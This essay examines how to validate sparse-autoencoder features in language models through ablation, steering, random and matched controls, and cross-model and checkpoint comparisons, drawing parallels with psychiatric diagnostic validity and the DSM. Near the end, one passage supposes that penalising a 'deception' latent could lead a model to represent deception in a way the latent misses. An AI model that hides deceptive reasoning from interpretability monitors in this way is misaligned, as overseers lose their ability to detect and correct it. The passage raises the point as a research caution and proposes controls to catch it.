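Both operations move the activations along one latent's direction. Suppose latent $j$ has activation $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, and a researcher wants to set, or "clamp", its activation to $\alpha$. The researcher encodes the model's activations $h$ with the SAE, replaces $z_j$ with $\alpha$, decodes the result and adds back the original reconstruction error. Everything else cancels, leaving

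$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_j)\, d_j .$$

The rest of the model then runs on $h'$ instead of $h$. Ablation sets $\alpha$ to zero, while steering sets it to some other value or adds a fixed multiple of $d_j$ to $h$.

Ablation and clamping can change the model's activations by very different amounts. If a latent's current activation is 3 and its highest recorded activation is 8, ablation subtracts 3 units of its direction, while clamping it to ten times its maximum adds 77 units.

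Without the error term, the experiment would also remove everything the SAE fails to reconstruct. Another solution is to run the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the latent and compare the outputs.

### Necessity and sufficiency

If ablating an "Arabic text" latent makes the model worse at predicting Arabic, the model's usual performance on those passages depended on the latent's contribution. If nothing changes, the model may not use the latent, or other latents may carry the same information. Ablating several related latents together can help distinguish these explanations. Ablating an inactive latent changes nothing because $z_j$ is already zero.

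Steering tests whether changing the latent is sufficient to change the model's behavior. If raising the latent makes the model answer an English question in Arabic, then raising it was enough to produce Arabic, given everything else in the model's state. The model might still normally choose its language in some other way.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit on what an intervention can show, using refusal as an example. If changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, researchers can conclude only that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions they tested, not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new kinds of attack.

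### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In the best-known steering experiment, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet. They had labelled one latent "Golden Gate Bridge" because of the text that activated it. When they clamped it to ten times its maximum activation at every token, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a "transit infrastructure" latent to five times its maximum had a milder effect. When asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model suggested walking across a bridge instead of just walking.

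This was better evidence for the labels than more examples of activating text would have been. The researchers had chosen the labels without looking at the latents' effects, and then intervened on prompts where the latents were inactive, so the effects could easily have had nothing to do with bridges.

The interventions are weaker evidence about how the model normally uses these latents, because Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results usually required activations outside the range they had observed in ordinary text. Similarly, drinking far too much water can cause seizures, but this does not mean that water causes seizures in people who drink normal amounts.

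Amplifying a latent can turn a negligible effect into a large one. Suppose the latent's maximum activation is 8 and its direction overlaps with the output weights for "bridge" by 0.05. Ignoring rescaling, the latent at its maximum raises that token's score by 0.4, which multiplies its odds by about 1.5. At ten times the maximum, it raises the score by 4, which multiplies the odds by about 55.

Most models rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, which limits this effect but can also shrink the original activations. If the added vector is perpendicular to them and three times as long, they shrink to about 32 percent of their former size. The intervention then weakens everything else the model was representing, so the resulting behaviour may partly reflect that loss.

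Templeton and colleagues suspect that high values are necessary because a latent is normally active alongside several related ones, and they changed only one at a time. If so, raising the whole group to ordinary levels should have a similar effect. Ablating the latents on text about the bridge would test more directly how the model normally uses them.

Other experiments in the same paper come closer to normal use. One latent fired on many kinds of errors in code. Raising it on correct code made the model predict an error message, and clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output of correct code. Effects in both directions are harder to explain as general damage to the model. However, a standard SAE latent never has a negative activation on its own, so the second experiment still used a value that doesn't occur in normal use.

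The researchers also ablated latents that were active at their natural strengths. They gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents that most favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany" included ones for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt instead asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which doesn't require identifying the state, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had large effects, but the California latent did not.

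Activation alone would not have revealed this, because the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the first prompt. Three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and ablation revealed no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts.

### One drug, several diagnoses

Psychiatrists cannot define a disorder by the drug that relieves it. Fluoxetine, for example, can help people with depression, panic disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or bulimia. This does not make them one illness, because the drug may affect something they have in common. A drug's success also does not show what caused the symptoms, just as aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin.

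Steering with many different latents could make a model write sad stories, including latents for grief, illness or minor-key music, because all of them make sad words more likely. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents whose directions lie close to that of a probe for the target behaviour tend to steer about equally well. Successful steering therefore does not show which of several neighbouring latents the model normally uses, or whether they are separate features.

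### Doses and controls

A more informative experiment varies the strength of the intervention. The researcher might clamp the latent to zero, to its typical activation when active, to its maximum, and to two, five and ten times its maximum. If the latent works as its label suggests, the predicted effect should appear within the normal range and grow as the activation increases. An effect that appears only at five times the maximum, just as the text becomes incoherent, is much weaker evidence.

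Researchers need to compare the effect of each dose with the effects of random vectors of the same length, because any large enough change to the activations will change the output. With 19 random vectors, a latent that is no better than a random vector has a 5 percent chance of producing the largest effect.

Random directions are a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, they barely overlap with any direction the model uses. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) used several controls at once and fixed the intervention strength in advance. All 15 SAE dictionaries restored a degraded readout better than a random direction of equal length, but only two did better than the difference in means, which is the average activation on one class of inputs minus the average on another. Three SAEs that differed only in their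 seed restored 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5 percent, so testing a single SAE could have given a misleading result.

A stricter control uses other latents from the same SAE. Hoang and colleagues selected small sets of latents that were active on almost every example of a task, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word that followed it. They compared the effect of ablating each set with the effect of ablating 20 sets of other latents, matched for size, firing frequency and average strength. On a task that required matching trigger words to labels, ablating nine latents in a Top-k SAE cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while ablating the matched sets left it at 93.6 percent on average.

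Intervening on the targeted sets lowered accuracy more than the average control did in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although in one combination the drop was only 4.3 percentage points. These results show that the sets matter, but not that each latent in them does.

The researcher should also measure effects that the label does not predict, such as worse grammar, lower accuracy on unrelated questions or more text about neighbouring concepts. Otherwise, a latent that disrupts everything could seem to have the predicted effect.

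### A double dissociation

A researcher can separate two similar features using a design from the study of brain injuries. If damage to one brain area impairs reading but not speech, reading may just be easier to disrupt. Finding that damage to another area impairs speech but not reading would rule out that explanation. The two findings together are called a double dissociation.

Suppose an SAE has latents labelled "sarcasm" and "irony". A model answers 80 percent of questions correctly on each of two tests, one for recognizing sarcasm and one for irony. The table shows how far accuracy falls after each ablation. All the numbers are invented.

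| Latent removed | Fall on sarcasm questions | Fall on irony questions |
|---|---|---|
| "Sarcasm" | 24 points | 5 points |
| "Irony" | 6 points | 19 points |

Each latent matters much more on its own test. The size of the dissociation is

$$(24 - 5) - (6 - 19) = 32$$

points. With 500 questions in each test, the margin of error is about eight points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

If both latents were fragments of one feature, the second row might instead show falls of 12 and 2.5 points. The same calculation would then give 9.5 points, even though both latents affect the two tests in the same proportion. A positive result is therefore not enough to show that the latents are separate features. Intervening on each latent should also lower the score on its own test more than intervening on the other latent does, as in the table.

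This pattern could still have a trivial cause. The SAE may have split one feature by context, with one latent firing on social media posts and the other on novels. If the "irony" latent never fires on the sarcasm questions, removing it cannot affect them, and the experiment adds nothing to what the activations already showed. The researcher can guard against this by matching the two tests for topic and style, and by adding each latent's direction at an ordinary strength to the same neutral passages. If the two additions have the same effects, later components probably do not distinguish the latents.

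High doses make the effects of similar features harder to separate. If the "sarcasm" and "irony" directions have a cosine of 0.3, adding 5 units of "sarcasm" also moves the activations 1.5 units along the "irony" direction. Adding 50 units moves them 15 units, which could be more than the "irony" latent ever contributes itself.

The design also cannot detect when one latent merges two features that always occur together, whichever other latent it is compared with.

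### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, ran Anthropic-style experiments on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a public set of SAEs, and reproduced the basic results. A latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Steering it upwards changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and steering it downwards suppressed a mention of coffee. Steering generally worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.

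Other latents were less predictable:

- *Tennis.* The prompt was "My favorite sport is", and the unsteered model chose baseball. With a steering coefficient of 1 it chose soccer, and with 2 it chose tennis.
- *The effects of coffee on health.* A coefficient of 5 made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. At 6 and 8 it named tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to break down.
- *Pigeons and airborne topics.* When asked for an example of a bird, the model switched from a hummingbird to an American robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10. It never named a pigeon.

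The soccer result may be weaker evidence than it seems. Ronge and colleagues sampled the model's answers with some randomness, using a fixed seed, and did not test random directions for comparison. If baseball and soccer were both likely answers, a small push in almost any direction might have changed the answer. The pigeon result is harder to dismiss because it was the same at three strengths, although the latent's odd label may be wrong.

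Intervention sometimes helped correct a label. A latent in a late layer was labelled "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered it strongly downwards on a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Both the latent's activity and its effects fitted the letters "coff" better than the drink.

The researchers also found five coffee latents in one layer. For each, they chose ten words or phrases that fitted its description, such as "WiFi" for the latent about cafés and coffee culture, and measured how strongly each of the five latents fired on them. After rescaling, the intended latent was the most active on only two of the five lists. This could mean that the descriptions are poor, that the SAE split one feature arbitrarily, or both. The test measured only activation, so we don't know whether a double dissociation would separate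 the latents by their effects.

Ronge and colleagues recommend paying less attention to what features represent and more to whether interventions have reliable effects. They compare this to drug approval, which requires careful trials but not a complete account of how the drug works. That standard is reasonable for controlling a model, but it does not replace validation, because a drug can pass its trials even if the patients it helps do not all have the same illness.

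### What a feature encodes and what it does

A latent can have a clear label and a real effect without having the same effect every time. Hoang and colleagues studied this by ablating single latents in up to 64 contexts each. For context $c$, let $\Delta_c$ be the resulting change in the scores of all possible next tokens. Their main measure of consistency is the average cosine between these changes:

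$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \ne c'} \cos(\Delta_c, \Delta_{c'}) ,$$

where $n$ is the number of contexts. A value near 1 means that removing the latent pushes the output in the same direction every time.

Across three SAEs, 10,632 of the latents selected for changing which country the model assigns to a city had enough data to analyse. Only 25 of these had effects that followed a single direction. Between 14 and 36 percent, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. For latents selected on copying, rule-following and translation tasks, the effects followed a single direction in only 3 of 239 cases.

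Inconsistent effects on tokens do not necessarily count against a feature. A latent that helps the model copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, even if it always does the same job. The test is whether removing it impairs copying, whatever the word. Effects could also vary for a "France" latent, where one might expect more consistency. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing such a latent could favour other countries in one prompt and other languages in another. Their results come from a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, and many latents fitted none of their categories.

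*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. Few latents scored high on both. This matters for the view of features as property clusters, because a match between a feature's inputs and outputs is one of the more informative signs of a cluster. Removing latents with low output scores made SAE steering two to three times better.

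### SAE features against simpler directions

Researchers who already know which concept they want can find a direction for it without an SAE. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the options on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts per layer tested. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one gives zero overall. Detection scores measure how well a method ranks text with the concept above text without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

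| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Using labelled examples to choose latents made detection much better but steering slightly worse. So a latent that detects a concept well may not be a good way to produce it. For every steering method, stronger interventions made the model follow instructions less well.

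Some of the SAEs' poor performance may come from their labels. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatically written descriptions, which often focus on individual words and miss broader themes. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead used tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each tag to the latents that fired most consistently on posts with that tag, filtered out latents with low output scores, and chose a steering strength for each latent. On several sites, SAE steering then did about as well as the LoRA result from *AxBench*, but still worse than prompting.

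Removing the output filter made only a modest difference, so latents chosen just for matching a tag often had the corresponding effect, which is encouraging for validation. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each site, so their result shows that some latents both detect and produce a concept. The lower scores in *AxBench* are a better guide to what happens when someone picks a latent by its published label.

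## Following the feature across training, contexts and models

A steering experiment tests one finished model, usually on a few kinds of prompt. Further training could remove the feature or change what it responds to, and another model might not have it. Robins and Guze's last two phases, follow-up and family study, address similar doubts about a diagnosis. Both were central when Robins and Guze tried their method on schizophrenia.

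### The case for two illnesses

Some patients diagnosed with schizophrenia recover, while others stay ill for decades. Psychiatrists in the 1960s thought they could often tell the two groups apart at the start. Signs of a good prognosis included a sudden onset, a stressful event just before it, a well-adjusted earlier life and symptoms of depression.

Patients with good-prognosis schizophrenia might have a mild form of schizophrenia or another illness that looks like it. In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, Robins and Guze used follow-up and family studies to decide between the two. Patients with good and poor prognoses differed in how they fared later and in which illnesses their relatives had. Robins and Guze concluded that good-prognosis schizophrenia is a different illness, and DSM-III later gave it a separate name, schizophreniform disorder.

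McCabe, Fowler and colleagues (1971), from the same department, compared the families of schizophrenia patients in *Familial differences in schizophrenia with good and poor prognosis*. They used fixed criteria to select patients with each prognosis and investigated the families blindly. The families of poor-prognosis patients had significantly more schizophrenia, more neurosis and more illness overall, but less affective disorder (depression and mania). If good-prognosis patients simply had a milder illness, we would expect their families to have less of every disorder, so the extra affective disorder in their families is the best evidence that they have a separate illness.

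The follow-up evidence is less clear. The psychiatrist George Vaillant followed 51 patients who had recovered fully after a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Over an average of ten years, 31 stayed well apart from a few brief relapses. The other 20 became chronically ill and spent a quarter of the time in hospital. On first admission, these 20 had shown the signs of a good prognosis as often as the other 31, except that slightly fewer had depressive features or a family history of affective psychosis. Vaillant concluded that patients who recover need not have a separate type of illness. But he studied only patients who had recovered once, so his results don't show how well the signs predict that first recovery.

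Later definitions made the question harder to test. According to *How "mood‐incongruent psychosis" was included under affective disorders in the DSM‐III*, the Feighner criteria for schizophrenia excluded anyone with enough depressive or manic symptoms for an affective diagnosis. Affective disorders run in families, so this rule alone would lower their rate among the relatives of the remaining patients, and a low rate in a family study that uses these criteria is partly a result of the definition.

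### How a continuum produces the same evidence

In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky reply that raised rates among relatives fit continuous variation just as well. A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that liability to an illness follows a normal distribution, that it correlates 0.4 between close relatives, and that doctors diagnose the 1 percent of people with the highest liability. If $X$ is a patient's liability, $Y$ a relative's and $t$ the cutoff, then

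$$P(Y>t) = 0.01 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y>t \mid X>t) \approx 0.087 .$$

Patients' relatives are almost nine times as likely as other people to receive the diagnosis, even though the cutoff is arbitrary. They are also about five times as likely to fall within the next 2 percent of the scale, where a doctor might diagnose something milder.

Real families show a similar pattern. *A family study of schizophrenic and normal control probands* covered 750 close relatives of patients and of healthy people. Chronic schizophrenia affected 5.8 percent of the patients' relatives and 0.6 percent of the others. The patients' relatives also had higher rates of schizotypal personality disorder, a milder condition with some similar symptoms (14.6 against 2.1 percent), and of paranoid personality disorder (7.3 against 2.3 percent). These results are good evidence that something runs in the families, but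 they don't show where one disorder ends and another begins.

Two scales of severity, one for psychosis and one for mood, can explain the extra affective disorder that McCabe and colleagues found, which a single scale cannot easily do. If patients vary continuously on both scales, and both traits are partly inherited, then any rule that puts patients with mood symptoms in the good-prognosis group will also give that group more relatives with mood disorders. By 2003 there was some genetic support for an overlap between psychotic and mood disorders, since three chromosome regions linked to bipolar disorder also seemed to contribute to schizophrenia.

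### Following a feature over time

Psychiatric follow-up takes years. *Long-Term Course of Schizophrenic Illness* re-examines a study in which Bleuler followed 208 patients over 23 years, inquiring about each patient at least three times and interviewing relatives or other informants. Language model developers often save checkpoints, copies of the model from different points in training, so a researcher can study a feature's history in an afternoon.

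Two measures from psychiatry apply directly to features. *Diagnostic change 10 years after a first episode of psychosis* defines prospective consistency as the share of patients with a diagnosis at the start who still have it at follow-up. Retrospective consistency is the share of patients with the diagnosis at follow-up who already had it at the start. *A Follow-up and Family Study of Schizophrenia* (Guze, Cloninger and colleagues, 1983) illustrates the difference. Among the 500 clinic patients it began with, those who met its criteria for schizophrenia usually kept the diagnosis for many years, but some who met the criteria at follow-up had not received the diagnosis at the start.

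For a latent, the "patients" can be tokens in a fixed collection of text. Suppose an "Arabic text" latent fires on 1,000 tokens before fine-tuning and on 4,000 afterwards, including 950 of the original ones. Its prospective consistency is 95 percent (950 of 1,000), but its retrospective consistency is 24 percent (950 of 4,000). A researcher who rechecked only the original examples would think little had changed, although the latent now fires mostly on tokens it didn't fire on before.

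The test should also cover the feature's effects, because a latent can keep its triggers after the model has stopped using it. When the old latent no longer works, a probe trained on the new model's activations can help to explain why:

| Old latent in the new model | New probe for the concept | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on the same text and has the same effects | Finds a similar direction | The feature has persisted |
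| Fires on the same text but has no effect | Finds a similar direction | Later components no longer read it |
| Does not fire | Finds a different direction that has the old effects | The feature has moved |
| Does not fire | Finds nothing | The model may have lost the feature |

Training a new SAE on the fine-tuned model and matching its latents to the old ones is less informative, because two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds already differ. If they share only 42 percent of their latents, as on Pythia, a 38 percent match between SAEs from before and after fine-tuning may mean that fine-tuning changed very little. The match rate is informative only when compared with the rate for two seeds on an unchanged model.

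A chat model usually keeps many of its base model's features. Minder and colleagues found that most of the latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model in a standard crosscoder were also in the base model. But their test only covers what the activations contain, so a concept present in both models could still have different effects in each.

Checkpoints can also help test whether a feature is a cluster held together by a mechanism. Even a network with random weights can yield latents that respond to particular words, so an "Arabic text" latent might detect Arabic quite well before training begins. If removing it starts to harm predictions only after 10,000 training steps, training produced its effects but not necessarily its triggers. Researchers can also fine-tune the model on English alone. If this weakens the components that write the Arabic direction, the components that read it should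 have less influence on the output too. If the feature's effects don't change, something else was producing them.

The latent should also be tested on new kinds of text. A researcher who found it in news articles could measure its recall and the effect of removing it in poetry, text messages, legal contracts and code comments. A researcher who selects only the latents that pass in all these settings cannot then present their stability as a discovery.

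### Red hair and large noses

Finding a feature in many models rather than one may be only weak evidence that it is real. The equivalent argument about families is weak, as *Reflections on the Relationship Between Psychiatric Genetics and Psychiatric Nosology* (2006) explains using an invented "syndrome Z", whose criteria are a height of over six feet, red hair and a large nose. Each of these traits runs in families, so the syndrome does too, and it passes Robins and Guze's family test. Most real disorders would also pass, but so would a great many arbitrary combinations of traits.

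A syndrome Z is easy to construct for language models. One example is a latent that fires on capitalized French words in legal documents. Any model trained on a broad collection of text is likely to represent capital letters, French and legal language in some way, so an SAE on another model could well find the same combination. Finding it again would not show that either model treats the combination as a unit.

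Family studies are more useful for comparing two diagnoses. If patients who meet one definition of a disorder have more affected relatives than patients who meet another, that is a reason to prefer the first definition. Researchers can also check whether disorder B is unusually common among the relatives of people with disorder A. Twin studies estimate the genetic correlation between two disorders, which is the extent to which the same genes influence both. This correlation is very high for major depression and generalized anxiety disorder, but lower for major depression and fear of animals.

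The same approach could help show whether the "sarcasm" and "irony" features share a mechanism. A researcher might fine-tune 30 copies of a model on different data, then measure in each copy how much removing each feature harms the model's performance on a matching test. If the two effects rise and fall together across the copies, the features probably share a mechanism. The researcher would also need to measure an unrelated feature, such as "Arabic text", for comparison, because fine-tuning that damages the whole model could weaken all three effects.

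No correlation, however high, proves by itself that two things are the same. Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, both inflammatory bowel diseases, share some genetic risk factors but not others. A combined analysis of ten studies found six chromosome regions with suggestive links to Crohn's disease, and the only region tentatively linked to ulcerative colitis was one of those six. *Reflections* suggests that such a pattern does not easily settle how to classify the diseases. If sarcasm and irony shared one of six components, a researcher would likewise have to decide whether to treat them as one thing or two.

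### An adoption study for models

Features can also recur because models learn from overlapping text, just as illnesses can run in families because relatives share a home. Twin and adoption studies can separate the effects of genes from those of a shared home.

Researchers can run the equivalent of an adoption study by varying the text and the architecture separately. Directions from models of different sizes are not comparable, so they would match latents by how closely their activations correlate on the same passages. The SAEs also need to be trained on the same text, because SAEs trained on different text share only some latents even on a single model, and this could look like a difference between the models. The table gives invented results for the share of one model's latents that have a match in a second model.

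| Second model | Trained on the same text | Trained on different text |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, new starting weights | 60 percent | 25 percent |
| Different architecture | 55 percent | 22 percent |

Here, changing the text lowers the share by 33 to 35 points, while changing the architecture lowers it by only 3 to 5. The recurrence would therefore depend mainly on the text. Some of the remaining matches could come from the test passages, because even untrained networks preserve differences between words. Repeating the comparison with untrained networks would show how many matches arise this way.

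A feature that depends on the text can still be real. Two models may have learned the same mechanism for Arabic because both needed to predict it, or they may have learned different ones. If one model recognized Arabic by its script and another by its common words, their latents would fire together almost perfectly on ordinary text. But only the second model's latent would fire on Arabic written in Latin letters, and perhaps only the first model's would fire on Persian, which uses a similar script but mostly different words. To distinguish a shared mechanism from the effect of shared text, researchers need to test the models on inputs where the possible mechanisms would behave differently, then ablate the components that seem responsible.

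Researchers can also change the training text of small models. Suppose a latent for Arabic political news appears in every model whose training text nearly always pairs Arabic with political news. If models trained on Arabic text about many subjects have a latent for Arabic alone instead, then the pairing produced the original latent.

### When a label changes the thing it names

Follow-up relies on the assumption that diagnosing people does not change their condition. When it does, Hacking called this a looping effect. Tsou describes Hacking's best-developed example, multiple personality disorder. In the nineteenth century, doctors regarded it as a special form of hysteria. During the 1970s, case reports linked it to sexual abuse in childhood, and patients came to understand themselves as people who had coped with abuse by dissociating. These changes in the patients contributed to a change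 in the diagnosis, and by the mid-1980s repeated child abuse had become the accepted primary cause.

Hacking calls categories like this interactive kinds, and contrasts them with indifferent kinds such as quarks, which are not changed by what people call them. A feature is normally an indifferent kind, unless developers train the model on its label.

Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, did this deliberately with Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 numbers in its residual stream as markers for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. They then trained the model on about 100 million tokens of artificial text in two stages. In the first, they wrote the correct marker values into every layer themselves. In the second, they stopped doing so and trained the model to produce the values, using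 the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{marker}} .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ measures how badly the model predicts text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{marker}}$ is the average squared error in the markers, and $\lambda_t$ grows during training.

Changing the markers changed what the model wrote, even though it could have filled them in correctly without using them. Ye and Cui describe the markers as inert because the model still had 3,056 other numbers in which to represent the same concepts. When asked for a funny story, it wrote about a dog named Rover with "animals" and "dogs" on, and about an owl and a squirrel with "animals" on and "dogs" off. Adding "programming" to "animals" and "dogs" produced a story about a dog that learns to code.

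The concepts also became harder to detect elsewhere in the model. Probes on the original model, using all 3,072 numbers, detected the five concepts with 82.3 percent accuracy on average. After training, probes on the 3,056 unreserved numbers reached 71.9 percent. The fall was largest for cats, from 77.8 to 59.7 percent. Accuracy for finance, which had no marker, fell by only 1.6 points, so general damage from training doesn't explain the result. A "cats" feature from an SAE trained on the original model would have depended on numbers that now carried much less information about cats.

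Ye and Cui attribute the change to efficiency. Once a concept is reliably available in one place, a second copy takes up room that the model could use for something else. The first stage of training gave the model a reason to use the markers, although Ye and Cui write that nothing in the training required it to. They say this stage was meant to "build dependence". The correct markers indicated which concepts a text would need, sometimes before the relevant words appeared, so reading them helped the model predict the text. A model trained only with the second stage would be a better test of whether markers that begin as labels become features on their own.

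The experiment still shows that a researcher's category can become part of how a model works. Tsou's condition for looping to matter is that many patients change in the same way. That condition is much easier to meet in a model, because a training update changes the one set of weights that the model uses for every input.

The effect could also run in the other direction. If developers penalized a model whenever its "deception" latent fired, the model might become more honest, or it might represent deception in some other way that the latent misses. In either case the latent would stop firing, and the earlier evidence for it would no longer apply. To tell these outcomes apart, the developers would need a test of deceptive behaviour that does not use the latent, and a copy of the model trained in the same way but without the penalty.

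## Weighing tests that disagree

A feature can do well on some tests and badly on others. An "Arabic text" latent might fire on the right passages and change the output as expected from its label, yet turn up in only one of five training runs. Someone then has to decide whether the feature counts as validated, much as DSM committees do for a diagnosis when the evidence is mixed.

### The DSM's eleven validators

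The committee that oversees changes to the DSM uses 11 validators in three groups. Antecedent validators concern what comes before the illness, concurrent validators what accompanies it, and predictive validators what follows it. The examples in the table come from Solomon's *On Validators for Psychiatric Categories* (2022). Asterisks mark the six high-priority validators.

| Group | Validator | Example |
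|---|---|---|
| Antecedent | Familial aggregation* | If one twin has schizophrenia, the other has it about 50 percent of the time in identical pairs and 5 percent in fraternal pairs |
| | Sociodemographic and cultural factors | Eating disorders are most common in adolescent girls and young women |
| | Environmental risk factors | Trauma precedes PTSD |
| | Prior psychiatric history | Long-lasting mild depression makes major depression more likely |
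| Concurrent | Cognitive, emotional and personality correlates outside the criteria | People with major depression often score high on neuroticism |
| | Biological markers* | A single gene identifies Huntington's disease |
| | Patterns of comorbidity | ADHD and autism often occur together |
| | Degree or nature of impairment* | Schizophrenia usually causes serious impairment, while depression ranges from mild to severe |
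| Predictive | Diagnostic stability* | Schizophrenia rarely turns into bipolar disorder |
| | Course of illness* | Bipolar disorder typically comes and goes |
| | Response to treatment* | Lithium helps people with bipolar disorder |

### No agreed way to add them up

According to Solomon, the committee has not published its reasons for giving these six priority, or said how much more they count. She finds an independent argument for only one of them, response to treatment. It involves an intervention, while the others are observations, and several philosophers of science regard interventions as especially strong evidence about causes. But as the example of fluoxetine showed, response to treatment often does little to tell illnesses apart.

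Major depression has evidence under all 11 headings, so a simple count would rank it among the best-validated diagnoses in the manual. But its biological markers are inaccurate, its treatments also help people with other disorders, and it often occurs with anxiety. In the DSM-5 field trials, clinicians agreed on the diagnosis with a kappa of only 0.28.

At first, Kendler relied on the overall balance of evidence. In 1980 he concluded that delusional disorder is not a mild form of schizophrenia, even though the two sometimes ran in the same families and antipsychotics helped with both. By 1990 he thought this balance would not settle every case. For schizotypal personality disorder, family studies supported a narrower definition than clinical symptoms did. He suggested that committees decide such cases by discussing their values openly.

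In 2021 Solomon and Kendler compared five ways to handle mixed evidence:

1. Judge it informally.
2. Judge it informally, but give some validators more weight.
3. Combine it with a formal procedure.
4. Accept that it does not settle the question.
5. Let broader values help decide.

A formal procedure would treat every diagnosis alike, but someone has to choose the procedure, and different procedures can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. The last two options may help a committee agree, but they don't make the agreed category more valid. The usual methods of evidence-based medicine don't help much either, because they rank randomized trials highest, and these trials can measure only one validator, response to treatment.

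The committee's 2021 guide gives validity more weight than reliability, usefulness or avoiding harm. Solomon questions this because the other goals are easier to reach. The goals can also conflict. A broad definition of autism, for example, entitles more children to support at school but may confuse research into underlying mechanisms. She proposes that one committee consider all these goals from the start, with patients, ethicists and experts in law, education and public health among its members. It would also need people who remember why earlier committees decided as they did, so that new evidence can reopen a decision. She admits that there is no algorithm for combining the goals, so people would still have to make trade-offs, but her proposals would make these more explicit and better informed.

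### Genes that cross diagnoses

Two high-priority validators can conflict, as they do for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Diagnostic stability supports keeping the two disorders apart, since few patients move from one diagnosis to the other. Genetics is evidence against separating them. Solomon cites reviews by Craddock and Owen from 2005 and 2010, which reported that genes associated with schizophrenia are also associated with bipolar disorder and autism. The DSM's list counts molecular genetics as a biological marker, so both validators have the asterisk that marks high priority, and priority cannot settle the disagreement.

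Neither finding is as decisive as it looks. Separate illnesses can share genes if the genes affect an early step in brain development and later events determine which illness follows. Diagnoses can be stable even if the illnesses lie on a continuum, because people can keep the same position on it for decades. For example, adults who are tall at 30 are still tall at 50, although tall people are not a separate kind.

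The same conflict could arise for "sarcasm" and "irony" latents. Disabling an early component might weaken both, which would suggest a single feature. But removing each latent might affect only its own task, which would suggest two. The researcher can then intervene at each layer in between to see where the two computations separate. If they share only the early component, the results are consistent.

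### Four ideas of validity

Validators are harder still to combine if psychiatrists disagree about what validity is. Zautra (2024), in *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis*, finds four conceptions in use, each belonging to a different framework for studying mental disorders. They would ask different questions about depression:

- *The DSM* treats depression as a syndrome. Its committees ask how well the validators support the diagnosis, with the most weight on prediction.
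- *HiTOP* replaces diagnoses with dimensions. Its researchers ask first whether the dimensions account for which symptoms occur together.
- *The network approach* treats depression as symptoms that cause one another, as when insomnia leads to fatigue. Its researchers ask whether a model of these links survives testing.
- *RDoC*, a US government research programme, starts from biology. Its researchers ask whether a brain circuit or other biological system underlies each psychological function.

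The same fact can therefore lead to opposite verdicts. A DSM committee treats the lack of a good biological marker as a weakness that good predictions can make up for. Thomas Insel, who directed the agency that launched RDoC, thought the same lack gave the DSM "0% validity". Zautra concludes that evidence alone cannot show which framework is best, and he recommends giving up on a single conception of validity. He thinks proponents of each framework should make its standards precise and criticize the other frameworks, while they all develop shared standards of usefulness.

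Zautra's own comparison suggests the frameworks are less isolated than this. HiTOP and RDoC researchers both test their categories against the course of illness and response to treatment, which are also on the DSM's list. Two psychiatrists can settle which classification better predicts recovery even if they disagree about what validity means.

Zautra also argues that diagnostic validity is not a form of construct validity, although many writers, including Tsou, have conflated the two. Robins and Guze did not mention construct validity or cite Cronbach and Meehl. In 1992 two researchers proposed validating DSM diagnoses the way psychologists validate tests, as an explicit alternative to Robins and Guze's method, but the DSM never adopted their proposal. Robert Kendell later wrote that statements about a diagnosis's validity are essentially about its predictive power.

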